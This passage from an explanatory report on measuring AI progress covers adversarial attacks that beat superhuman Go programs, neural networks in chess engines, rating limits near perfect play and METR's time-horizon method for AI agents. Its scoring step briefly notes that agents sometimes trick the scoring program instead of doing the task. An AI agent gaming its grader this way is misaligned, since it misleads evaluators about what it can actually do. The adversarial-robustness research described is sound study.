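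Neither would have shown that the method was about to change. The best clue was the strength of neural networks that played without search. Before AlphaGo, such networks won 11% of their games against Pachi and 12% against Fuego, a slightly weaker program. A few years earlier, hardly anyone would have expected a program without search to win any of these games.

After DeepMind published its results, the amount of search again helped predict playing strength. Shortly before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against its number of graphics chips and extended the line to about five minutes of thinking per move, which gave a rating of roughly 3500. Allowing for DeepMind's other improvements, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. Like the 200-points-per-ply rule in chess, the extrapolation worked over a short range and for a single design.

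### Beating KataGo without playing well

AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol was an early sign that a program could be extremely strong on average and still have serious weaknesses. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, wrote about how AlphaGo won games that had looked even to human experts. He later added that the way AlphaGo lost game 4 had at least partly invalidated the post.

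Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked systematically for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an adversary program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

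An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped that attack completely. The next adversary exploits a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

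| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 positions | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million positions | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, it needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and it still lost most of its fifty games. With so few games, the margin of error on its loss rate is wide, from about 58% to 84%, but the extra search clearly did not solve the problem.

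The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single set of ratings can describe all three results, because ratings put all players in one order. Based only on the 97% score, the Elo formula would rate the adversary over 600 points above KataGo.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS that was unaffiliated with the team, and also won after giving it nine handicap stones. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

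### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer beat it reliably, and won none of 50 games even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move with a slightly different version of the same trick.

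Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them.

- **Training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers continued with this. A new adversary won 65% of its games against the network of December 2023 at 4,096 positions per move, and another won 56% against the network of May 2024 at 65,536.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The team alternately trained KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, but the last one, which it had not yet trained against, won 42% of its games at 65,536 positions. A separately trained newcomer won 81% at 512 positions, after less than 5% of the training that the defended program had received.
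- **A different kind of network.** The team trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently. It had the same weakness with rings.

The third result makes it less likely that the original network design was the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains this way faces only an opponent with its own habits and blind spots. The defences did make attacks somewhat harder, and much more training of this kind might eventually make them impractical. But one of the new adversaries also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then loses a whole area because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of its games at 512 positions per move, so fixing the weakness involving rings would not have been enough.

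KataGo's rating still predicts the results of ordinary games, in which it beats every human player. The rating summarises results against opponents who try to play good Go, and they rarely create the positions that KataGo misjudges. Playing millions more games against them would shrink the error bars without testing those positions. A very high rating therefore does not show how a program will do against someone who has studied it to find a weakness, even if that person would lose to it in a normal game.

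## Neural networks in chess engines since 2017

### AlphaZero against Stockfish 8

In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that applied the method of AlphaGo Zero to chess. A neural network had less room to improve on existing programs in chess than in Go, because chess programs already had good evaluation functions and alpha–beta search refined over decades. AlphaZero was given only the rules and started from random play. As in Go, one network predicted move probabilities and the result, and Monte Carlo tree search used both. The main change was that the network predicted the expected score instead of the probability of winning, because chess games often end in draws.

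AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8, the 2016 winner of the online championship TCEC, after four hours of training. DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, so those four hours amounted to 20,000 chip-hours.

The first match had 100 games. A year later, DeepMind published the results of a longer match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The Elo formula converts the match scores into the rating gaps in the table.

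| | Published in 2017 | Published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Rating gap | 100 points | 52 points |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
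| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |

The first match drew many objections. In *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, Pineta reposted those of Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who thought the result meant little because the time control and Stockfish's settings were strange. Stockfish is built to identify critical positions and spend more time on them, which it could not do with a fixed minute per move. ChessBase recalls complaints that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer" and that Stockfish had too little memory for its hash tables (1 GB, according to the 2017 paper).

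The second match met most of these objections. Stockfish could manage its own time, and chess24 reported that Stockfish ran in the same configuration as in TCEC. AlphaZero also won by a large margin against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, and against a version with a strong opening book. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. Stockfish scored higher only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of the time.

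The second match didn't settle whether the hardware was fair, because there is no agreed way to compare graphics cards with processor cores. AlphaZero was designed for TPUs, which Stockfish can't make use of. Each TPU was roughly as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time, so AlphaZero ran on the equivalent of about four such cards, which is a powerful machine but not a supercomputer.

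Silver and colleagues likened AlphaZero's approach to the selective search that Shannon proposed in 1950. AlphaZero learned from its own games which moves to examine, and it chose them well enough to make up for examining a thousandth as many positions as its opponent.

### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero, so rating lists could not include it. Volunteers rebuilt the method in an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela or Lc0. Leela won a season of TCEC in 2019.

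Stockfish, which used a handwritten evaluation function, regained the title in October of that year by beating an engine derived from Leela. Its developers released version 11 in January 2020 and rated it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. This doesn't prove that Stockfish 11 would have beaten AlphaZero, since engines often gain more against their own earlier versions than against other opponents. But the older design was clearly still improving, and for a few months it was again the best in the world.

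### A small network inside alpha–beta search

Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020 but kept its alpha–beta search. The network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", replaced only the evaluation function. Programmers of shogi (Japanese chess) engines had used the idea first. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network was trained on millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching to a moderate depth.

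A large network such as Leela's would be far too slow for an engine that evaluates millions of positions per second. NNUE avoids most of this computation.

1. Each input to the network represents one kind of piece on one square, and each has its own list of weights.
2. The first layer, which is by far the largest, adds up the lists for all the pieces on the board. The engine keeps this total in memory.
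3. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the list for the knight on its old square and adds the list for its new one. A capture requires one more subtraction.
4. A few small layers turn the total into a score.

According to *Useful data*, a collection of test results from Stockfish's developers, switching off this shortcut in a 2023 version slowed the engine from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions per second and lowered its rating by about 68 points.

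Even with the shortcut, the network was slower than the handwritten function. Lichess, an online chess site, found that examining 2.25 million positions with the network took as long as examining 4 million with the handwritten function. This reduced search depth by about two plies. From the starting position, the last version with the handwritten function needed 40.6 million positions to reach 30 plies, and Stockfish 12, the first release with a network, needed 41.4 million. In the time the older version took to reach 30 plies, Stockfish 12 would have examined about 23 million positions and completed only 28 plies.

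But Stockfish became much stronger. In the developers' first test, over 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 rating points. In a second test, with more time and eight threads per engine, it gained 89 points. Search depth fell while playing strength rose, and both changes were far too large to be noise.

The network also seems to have absorbed knowledge that engines used to look up in endgame tablebases, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Access to the six-piece tables added about 16 points to each version of Stockfish from 7 to 11, but only 7 points to version 12 and 3 points to version 15.

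### Did ratings jump?

The Swedish rating list is well suited to checking for a discontinuity because its top rating rose by an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2017. The last column of the table below extends that trend from the 2017 value.

| Year | Leader | Rating | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Komodo 11 | 3406 | 3406 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 3460 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3529 | 3514 |
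| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 3567 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3578 | 3621 |
| 2022 | Leela | 3581 | 3675 |
| 2023 | Leela | 3586 | 3729 |

The top rating rose by 44 points in 2020, less than in an average year, and then almost stopped rising. The leaders from 2017 to 2021 all ran on the same eight-core machine, so new hardware did not affect the top rating in those years. Leela ran on a graphics card.

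The largest rise came in 2018, when Stockfish 9 finished 42 points above the trend, a discontinuity of 0.8 years. However, the trend includes gains from decades of faster computers. From 2008 to 2016, when the leaders' hardware did not change, the top rating rose by only 16 points a year. At that rate, the 2018 jump would equal five years of progress. Stockfish 9 had no neural network, so neural networks did not cause the jump.

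The Swedish list may have missed a real jump because its games were slow and run on a fast machine, conditions in which frequent draws shrink the rating gaps. Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobbyist's list, rated successive versions of Stockfish on one unchanged processor at three speeds. A jump appears at the fastest speed, where each side had 8 seconds per game plus a small increment. Stockfish gained 126 points from version 8 to version 11, or 39 a year. Version 12 came out seven and a half months after version 11 and was 168 points stronger. At the earlier rate, the gain would have been about 24 points. The other 144 points equal 3.7 years of progress at that rate.

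The table repeats this calculation for the other speeds. Its last row covers the developers' own tournament from *Useful data*, which used three sets of openings.

| Time per game | Earlier gain per year | Stockfish 11 to 12 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 | 168 | 3.7 years |
| 1 minute | 32 | 105 | 2.6 years |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds | 41 | 90 | 1.6 years |
| 5 seconds, developers' tournament | 37–45 | 174–217 | 3.5–4.2 years |

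So there was a modest discontinuity, similar in size to the four-year jump of 2008 and well below the ten years that AI Impacts used as its threshold for a large one. It was smaller in longer games. The network did not clearly speed up later progress. Between versions 12 and 18, Stockfish gained 42 points a year at the fastest speed, slightly more than before 2020, but only about 25 a year at each of the two slower speeds, less than before 2020.

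AlphaZero's lead was not much larger. Its 52 points in the longer match equal about one year of progress at the Swedish list's long-term rate, and its 100 points in the first match equal about two. Stockfish 8 was already 13 months old when DeepMind announced the first result. At the fixed-hardware rate of 16 points a year, the same leads would equal about three and six years, but that comparison makes little sense because AlphaZero ran on chips that no earlier engine had used.

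The way chess engines work changed far more than their results. Within three years, one program reached the top while examining a thousandth as many positions as its rival, and another did so through a change that slowed it to almost half its previous speed. A chart of ratings in slow games would barely show either change.

### Playing without a search tree

Networks can replace much of an engine's search, and in 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well one could play with none. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million human games. Stockfish 16 had scored the legal moves in each position, and the transformer learned to predict those scores. On each turn, it rated every legal move and played the one with the highest rating, so it looked at most one ply ahead.

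*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) points out that this agent was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 in a tournament against engines. Between two players in the same pool, a gap of 596 points would mean an expected score of 97% for the stronger one. Here the two pools have different zero points, and people in fast games probably punish the agent's mistakes less often than engines do.

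Miłosz and colleagues avoid the common description of these networks as grandmaster-level because ratings in online pools run well above those from formal tournaments. Apart from fast games on Lichess, the only record they found of the networks playing people was a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where grandmasters earn their titles.

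The strongest network of this kind is now Leela's Chessformer, also a transformer. It learned to predict how often a tree search had visited each move. Miłosz and colleagues trained it further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 chess puzzles and from 77% to 81% on forced mates in four moves. Its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly.

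The control experiment is more important for measurement. A copy trained only on puzzles improved most at solving puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in games. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game don't have one winning move to find, so a network can improve on a test while getting worse at the activity it was supposed to represent.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that evaluates a position in one pass might only recognise patterns, or it might work out later moves internally. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues used tactical puzzles to look for this kind of lookahead in one of Leela's networks.

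In one experiment, researchers replaced the network's internal activity for a single square with its activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the correct move. The reduction was small for most squares, but much larger for the squares where later moves in the winning line would land. In another experiment, they trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. It identified the network's best follow-up move, the one after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

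The first experiment is the stronger evidence because interfering with those squares changed the chosen move. A classifier can find information that a network never uses. But the evidence comes from selected puzzles with a clear best line. It shows that the network uses information about moves at least two plies after the one it is choosing, but not that it compares many alternative lines as a tree search does.

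Miłosz and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up in which Sandmann and colleagues studied what happens to such calculations in the network's later layers. In puzzles with a single winning move, the middle layers often found it, and the final layers then replaced it with a safer one. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted this bias toward safer moves inside the network, it played the winning move in most of these cases. Their network was smaller than Chessformer, which ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

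Reported depth doesn't include look-ahead inside a neural network. An engine's depth counter goes up when its search code makes a move on an internal board and examines the result. A neural network passes the position through a fixed number of layers without making moves on a board, and anything it computes about later moves is spread across the numbers in those layers. An agent that plays its network's first choice therefore has a nominal depth of zero, even when the network has correctly computed the agent's next two moves and the reply between them.

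The same is true of Stockfish to a lesser degree. Its network learned to predict the score that a search would produce, so each evaluation at the end of a line already contains some of the benefit of searching further. Search depth in plies does not include this look-ahead, which took place during training. Since version 14, the training data have also included billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. Stockfish's developers credit both the data and a new network design for that version's gains. For version 19, released in 2026, the developers had a Leela network rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

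### Returns to search in neural engines

Search still adds a great deal of strength, as a small experiment in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) shows. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style program, starting from random play, in 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards that cost $43.20 to rent. Braun then tested the trained network with different numbers of searches (passes down the tree) per move.

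| Searches per move | Rating | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Search added 1,593 points to an unchanged network, but half of that came from the first 100 searches and only 137 points came from the last tenfold increase. Heinz found the same pattern of diminishing returns in Fritz 6, an entirely different kind of engine.

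Each rating in the table is based on 100 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points. The drop from 469 to 189 is well outside that margin, but the drop from 189 to 137 is not. At the two highest settings, the program also examined more lines in parallel (4 and 16 at a time). This saves time but makes each search slightly less useful, so the last two gains may understate the value of extra search.

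These ratings are not comparable with human ratings or with those on the big rating lists. Braun's opponent was Stockfish 13, limited to a fixed number of positions per move, and the ratings for those limits come from Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021). The scale is rough at the bottom. In the match without search, the network earned a rating of 1,658 against one version of Stockfish and 1,717 against a slightly stronger one.

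AlphaZero's games with less time suggest that the returns to thinking time fall even further at the highest level of play. AlphaZero was 52 rating points ahead of Stockfish 8 with equal time and fell behind when it had somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of Stockfish's time. It thus lost 52 points over 3.3 to 4.9 halvings, or 11 to 16 points per halving. Hippke measured a similar value, 14 points per doubling, for Stockfish 8 at high speed. Draws partly explain these low values, because 84% of the games at equal time were draws.

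Braun also trained a much smaller network, with less than a thirteenth as many parameters, to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, it had a rating of 2,873, roughly what the full network achieved with 1,000. The smaller network therefore needed about a hundred times as many searches to play equally well, though it also ran faster, which made up a little of the difference. The number of searches predicts strength for a single network, but it is a poor guide to which of two networks will win.

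### Which measures kept their meaning

Long before 2017, the depths that different engines reported were not comparable, and since then the problem has become worse even between versions of Stockfish. *Useful data* lists how many positions each version needs to search to reach a given depth from the starting position. With 6.3 million positions, Stockfish 9 reaches 19 plies, Stockfish 12 reaches 24 and Stockfish 17 reaches 30. To reach 49 plies, Stockfish 10 needs about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17.

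Stockfish 17 is 241 to 439 points stronger than Stockfish 9 in Computer Chess Index's tests, but much of that gain came from better evaluation. Depth is still useful for comparing two searches by the same version of an engine, and positions per second for comparing two computers that run the same version, but neither figure can be used to rank different engines any more.

Time handicaps remained more useful than search depth after engines adopted neural networks, because they don't depend on how a program searches. DeepMind could use them to measure AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish even though the two programs' searches had no common unit. Stockfish's developers now use the same method. They found that Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds per game played about as well as Stockfish 14 with six times as long. With a minute per game, they estimated the factor at 16. The factor depends on the time allowed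 per game, so, like the value of a ply, it isn't constant.

Ratings also remained usable after engines adopted neural networks. They are calculated only from game results, so a single list can include engines with handwritten evaluation functions, engines with NNUE, and Leela. Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, puts Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela at 4080 in Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The 13-point gap between these two very different programs is within Leela's 21-point margin of error.

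TCEC results suggest a different order. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder notes that Stockfish beat Leela in each of the last six finals and asks whether the hardware was fair. The TCEC rules allow Stockfish 512 processor threads, and Leela has eight of the fastest consumer graphics cards. For CCRL's list, Leela used a single, much cheaper card. Since the two engines need different kinds of hardware, their order can depend on how much of each kind the organisers provide.

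## Chess ratings near perfect play

A rating is calculated from game results, so it can't reflect an improvement that doesn't change those results. Once two players are good enough to draw almost every game, most improvements don't change the results.

### How draws limit a rating gap

Suppose the stronger of two engines never loses. If a fraction D of their games are draws, it wins the rest and scores 1 − D/2. The Elo formula turns this score into the largest gap that a match between them can show:

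400 × log₁₀((2 − D)/D).

| Draw rate | Highest possible score | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |
| 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 98% | 51% | 7 points |

At a draw rate of 98%, the stronger engine can't be more than 7 points ahead, even if it finds the best move in every position and its opponent often misses it. The opponent's mistakes affect the rating only if they are large enough to lose a game. This limit applies to games between the two engines, so the gap may be larger on a rating list if one engine beats weaker opponents more often.

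Draws also reduce the scatter in the results, so a small gap isn't necessarily an uncertain one. Engine programmers therefore also use normalized Elo, which measures the gap relative to that scatter. *Progress Tracking* (2026), a page by the Reckless engine's developers, gives the simplest version as Elo/√(1 − D), where D is the share of games drawn. This formula converts the 35-point gap to 110 and the 7-point gap to 49.

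Very different matches can also produce the same rating gap. The Stockfish developers' FAQ describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing win. Stockfish beat Leela in the final of TCEC's season 27 with 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Both winners scored 58.5 out of 100, which corresponds to a gap of 60 rating points, but the loser won 18 games in the TCEC final and only two in the FAQ's example.

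### How often the best players draw

According to the FAQ, top engines of similar strength draw close to 100% of their games from balanced openings, especially when the games are longer and the hardware is powerful.

Correspondence chess, where the rules allow players to use engines, has reached a similar point. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games, all as draws (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026). Some of the remaining games may still be won, since uneventful games tend to finish first. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) reports winning the 32nd championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

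In 2025 the correspondence federation tried an event with the kind of unbalanced openings that engine tournaments use. One participant in the forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) was pleased to be playing in a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws.

### Unbalanced openings

In engine tournaments, the organisers choose openings that give one side, usually White, a clear advantage, aiming for positions on the border between a win and a draw. The two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. On Stockfish's current scale, an advantage of 1.00 means that White wins half the time against an equally strong opponent, and at 0.00 nearly every game is a draw.

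Suppose engine A wins 4% of its games with White from balanced openings, engine B wins 2%, and all other games are draws. A then scores 50.5% and leads by 3.5 rating points. From unbalanced openings, A might win 70% of its games with White and B 50%. A would then score 55% and lead by 35 points, although neither engine has changed.

The effect on real engines is large. *Useful data* reports matches of more than 70,000 games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14, with one minute per side per game. Stockfish 17 led by 72 points from roughly balanced openings and by 164 from unbalanced ones.

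Draws still made up 52% of the games in TCEC's season 26 final (*Season 26 superfinal statistics*, 2024) and 47% in season 27 (*Season 27 superfinal statistics*, 2025). Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, tests Stockfish with 30 minutes per side. Of 27,000 games from unbalanced openings, 63.4% were draws, and Black won 39 games.

This method also has a ceiling, because Black hardly ever wins. An engine can usually do no better than win with White and draw with Black, which gives a score of 75%, or a rating lead of 191 points. Stockfish 17 already leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points, so a stronger engine could add only 27 more before it had to start winning from the worse side of the opening.

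Openings that give White too large an advantage also hide differences between engines, because each engine wins its game with White and the pair is tied. In one TCEC division, the fourth-placed engine, Obsidian, had more of these tied pairs than any other engine. Chessdom, a chess news site, thought Obsidian might have won more with slightly less biased openings.

Unbalanced openings also test a different skill, that of converting or defending against an advantage that an engine would probably never concede from the normal starting position. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, asks whether engines in these tournaments are still really playing chess.

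The choice of openings can even change which engine comes out ahead. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game and Stockfish 14 had a minute, Stockfish 17 led by 7 points from unbalanced openings and trailed by 5 from balanced ones. Each result comes from more than 70,000 games, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### What recent Stockfish releases gained

The release notes for Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 each report a gain over the previous major version. The table compares these gains with Pohl's results from unbalanced openings and Computer Chess Index's results from balanced openings.

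| Versions | Release notes | Pohl, 30 minutes | Computer Chess Index, 8 seconds | 1 minute | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 17 | up to 46 | 35 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| 17 to 18 | up to 46 | 29 | 31 | 10 | 27 |
| 18 to 19 | up to 44 | 30 | | | |

Pohl's ratings have error margins of 3 to 9 points, and Computer Chess Index doesn't report any, so the smaller differences may be noise. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's list, found even less progress. It rated Stockfish 18 3 points above Stockfish 17, with an error margin of 5 points on each rating and draws in 73% of their games.

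The gains in the release notes can't simply be added up. Their sum, including the gain of up to 50 points that the developers gave for Stockfish 16, would make Stockfish 18 up to 142 points stronger than Stockfish 15. But in fast games that Schröder ran, Stockfish 18 led Stockfish 15 by 92 points, with 916 wins, 142 losses and 1,942 draws.

The gains also look steadier than the underlying progress. In the forum discussion *SF18 finally coming* (Uski, 2026), Pohl said that, as far as he understood, a new major version has to be 100 points of normalized Elo ahead of the last one. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Uski, 2025), a development version had passed that mark, leading Stockfish 17 by 103 normalized Elo points but only 42 ordinary ones.

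If Pohl is right, the nearly equal gains of 46, 46 and 44 points mainly reflect the release rule, and the time between releases is more informative. Stockfish 17 came out 14 months after Stockfish 16, Stockfish 18 almost 17 months after that, and Stockfish 19 just over seven months later. By the developers' own figures, the yearly gain therefore roughly doubled in 2026, from 33 points to more than 70.

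### One engine on several lists

Stockfish 18 has ratings from 3553 to 4093 on lists published in 2026.

| List | Conditions | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | balanced openings, 8 seconds per game | 3553 |
| Computer Chess Index | balanced openings, 1 minute | 3627 |
| Computer Chess Index | balanced openings, 2 minutes 24 seconds | 3665 |
| SCCT | "strong" openings | 3803 |
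| CCRL | Chess324, which shuffles some of the pieces | 3829 |
| Pohl | unbalanced openings, 30 minutes | 3875 |
| CCRL | Fischer Random | 4093 |

Much of this spread arises because each list sets its own zero point. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because no results against humans connect it to the human scale. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a person would have to keep playing Stockfish until they had at least a handful of draws and wins to make that connection.

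The rating gaps within a list, which don't depend on where its zero is set, also vary with the conditions. From Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 18, Computer Chess Index shows a gain of 521 points at 8 seconds per game but only about 350 at the two slower speeds. But slower games don't always shrink the gap. *Useful data* reports tests of 40,000 games each in which Stockfish 9 was 58 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at 10 seconds per game and 69 points stronger at one minute.

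The order at the top also depends on the conditions. In the CCRL ratings that Banks posted in September 2026, Reckless is 8 points ahead of Stockfish 18 in Fischer Random and 7 points behind in Chess324, though both differences are within the margins of error. In the TCEC final of April 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 (Blass, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026), a gap of 63 points, with a margin of error of up to about 50 points over 100 games.

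### How far engines are from perfect play

A perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. This doesn't determine its rating, because in a drawn position it can choose any move that keeps the draw, and some of those moves are much harder for the opponent to answer than others. Two perfect players could therefore score quite differently against the same imperfect opponents. The evidence on how much room for improvement is left is mixed.

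Endgame tablebases allow a direct comparison with perfect play, but only when few pieces remain. Six-piece tables added only about 3 rating points to Stockfish 15. They added 1.3 points to Stockfish 17.1 over 50,000 fast games, with a margin of error of 1.5 (*Useful data*). Consulting the tables takes time, which may hide a small benefit. Still, perfect knowledge of these endings now wins Stockfish few extra games, if any. This is little evidence of how close Stockfish is to perfect play in positions with twenty or thirty pieces, where no tables exist.

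Results in correspondence chess suggest that the best players who have engines and plenty of time rarely make a mistake large enough to lose from the normal starting position. But a game can contain many inaccuracies and still end in a draw.

Stockfish 14 looks further from perfect play when judged by how much extra thinking time helps it, since a perfect player would gain nothing. In the matches against Stockfish 17, giving Stockfish 14 eight times as long improved its result by 64 points from balanced openings and 118 from unbalanced ones. At a minute per game, it was therefore still making mistakes that lost it games.

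Two series of tests gave different results on whether newer versions of Stockfish gain less from 20% more time. In one, which used unbalanced openings, the gain fell from 38 points for Stockfish 7 to 25 for Stockfish 15. The other showed no clear decline, with gains of 33 points for Stockfish 7 and 29 for Stockfish 17.1 and margins of error of 8 and 4 points.

Draws don't explain all of the diminishing returns to search depth. For Stockfish, the tenth ply added 162 Elo points and the eighteenth added 52. In normalized Elo, which accounts for draws, the gain still fell from 278 to 105. Extending this curve to zero would be a poor way to estimate how strong perfect play is, because 18 plies is a shallow search for Stockfish. From the starting position, Stockfish 18 reaches that depth after searching about 180,000 positions, which takes well under a second.

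### When a rating curve flattens

Chess engines kept improving from 2020 to 2023, but the top rating on the Swedish list barely rose, so Our World in Data's chart levels off. Computer Chess Index recorded gains of 189, 119 and 91 points at its three speeds from Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 16, which were released over nearly the same period. The Swedish list's slow games probably produced too many draws to show much of this improvement. The same version of Leela also led the list in both of its last two years.

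When ratings level off, progress may have slowed or the test may no longer separate the best engines. The rating curve alone doesn't show which. A rising draw rate suggests that the problem is the test, as does a gap between engines that reopens when testers change the conditions. Tests of AI agents may also stop separating the best systems if they run short of very long tasks.

One alternative is to leave draws out of the rating calculation. A list in Schröder, *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, did this and rated Stockfish 13 at 4098, based on 1,157 wins and 46 losses. Another participant in the discussion expected such ratings to spread out in longer games instead of contracting. But the method discards most games between top engines, and it would rate an engine that won twice and drew 9,998 times infinitely far above its opponent.

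How Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 changes in longer games depends on the measure.

| Measure of the lead | 10 seconds per game | 1 minute per game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap, balanced openings | 108 points | 72 points |
| Rating gap, unbalanced openings | 165 points | 164 points |
| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to draw level | about 6 times | about 16 times |

Depending on the unit, the lead shrinks by a third, stays the same or grows, and all three results are correct. If a rating list switched from balanced to unbalanced openings in one-minute games, this lead would appear to more than double. Its compilers could test the same engines with both sets of openings and work out a conversion, but no single factor would work at both speeds, because unbalanced openings multiply the lead by 1.5 in the faster games and by 2.3 in the slower ones.

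## Time horizons of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, the best models completed about half of its tasks. By May 2026 the strongest model was close to the limit of what those tasks could measure. In November METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks, some of which called for judgment and had no answer that a computer could check.

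### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, almost all from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time for a person | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | research engineering in machine learning |

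One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster.

METR gets from tasks to a horizon in four steps.

1. **Time people.** Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task with the same instructions as the AI agent. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For attempts of one hour and four hours, that is two hours. Where METR has no usable human times, it relies on estimates.
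2. **Run the agent.** METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds back the results. The agent attempted each task about eight times in the original study and does so six times now.
3. **Score the runs.** A program marks each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as the speed of some code, the pass mark is set to match human performance. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.
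4. **Fit a curve.** METR finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures in

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

When t equals h, the part inside σ is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The human timing was expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

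### A worked example

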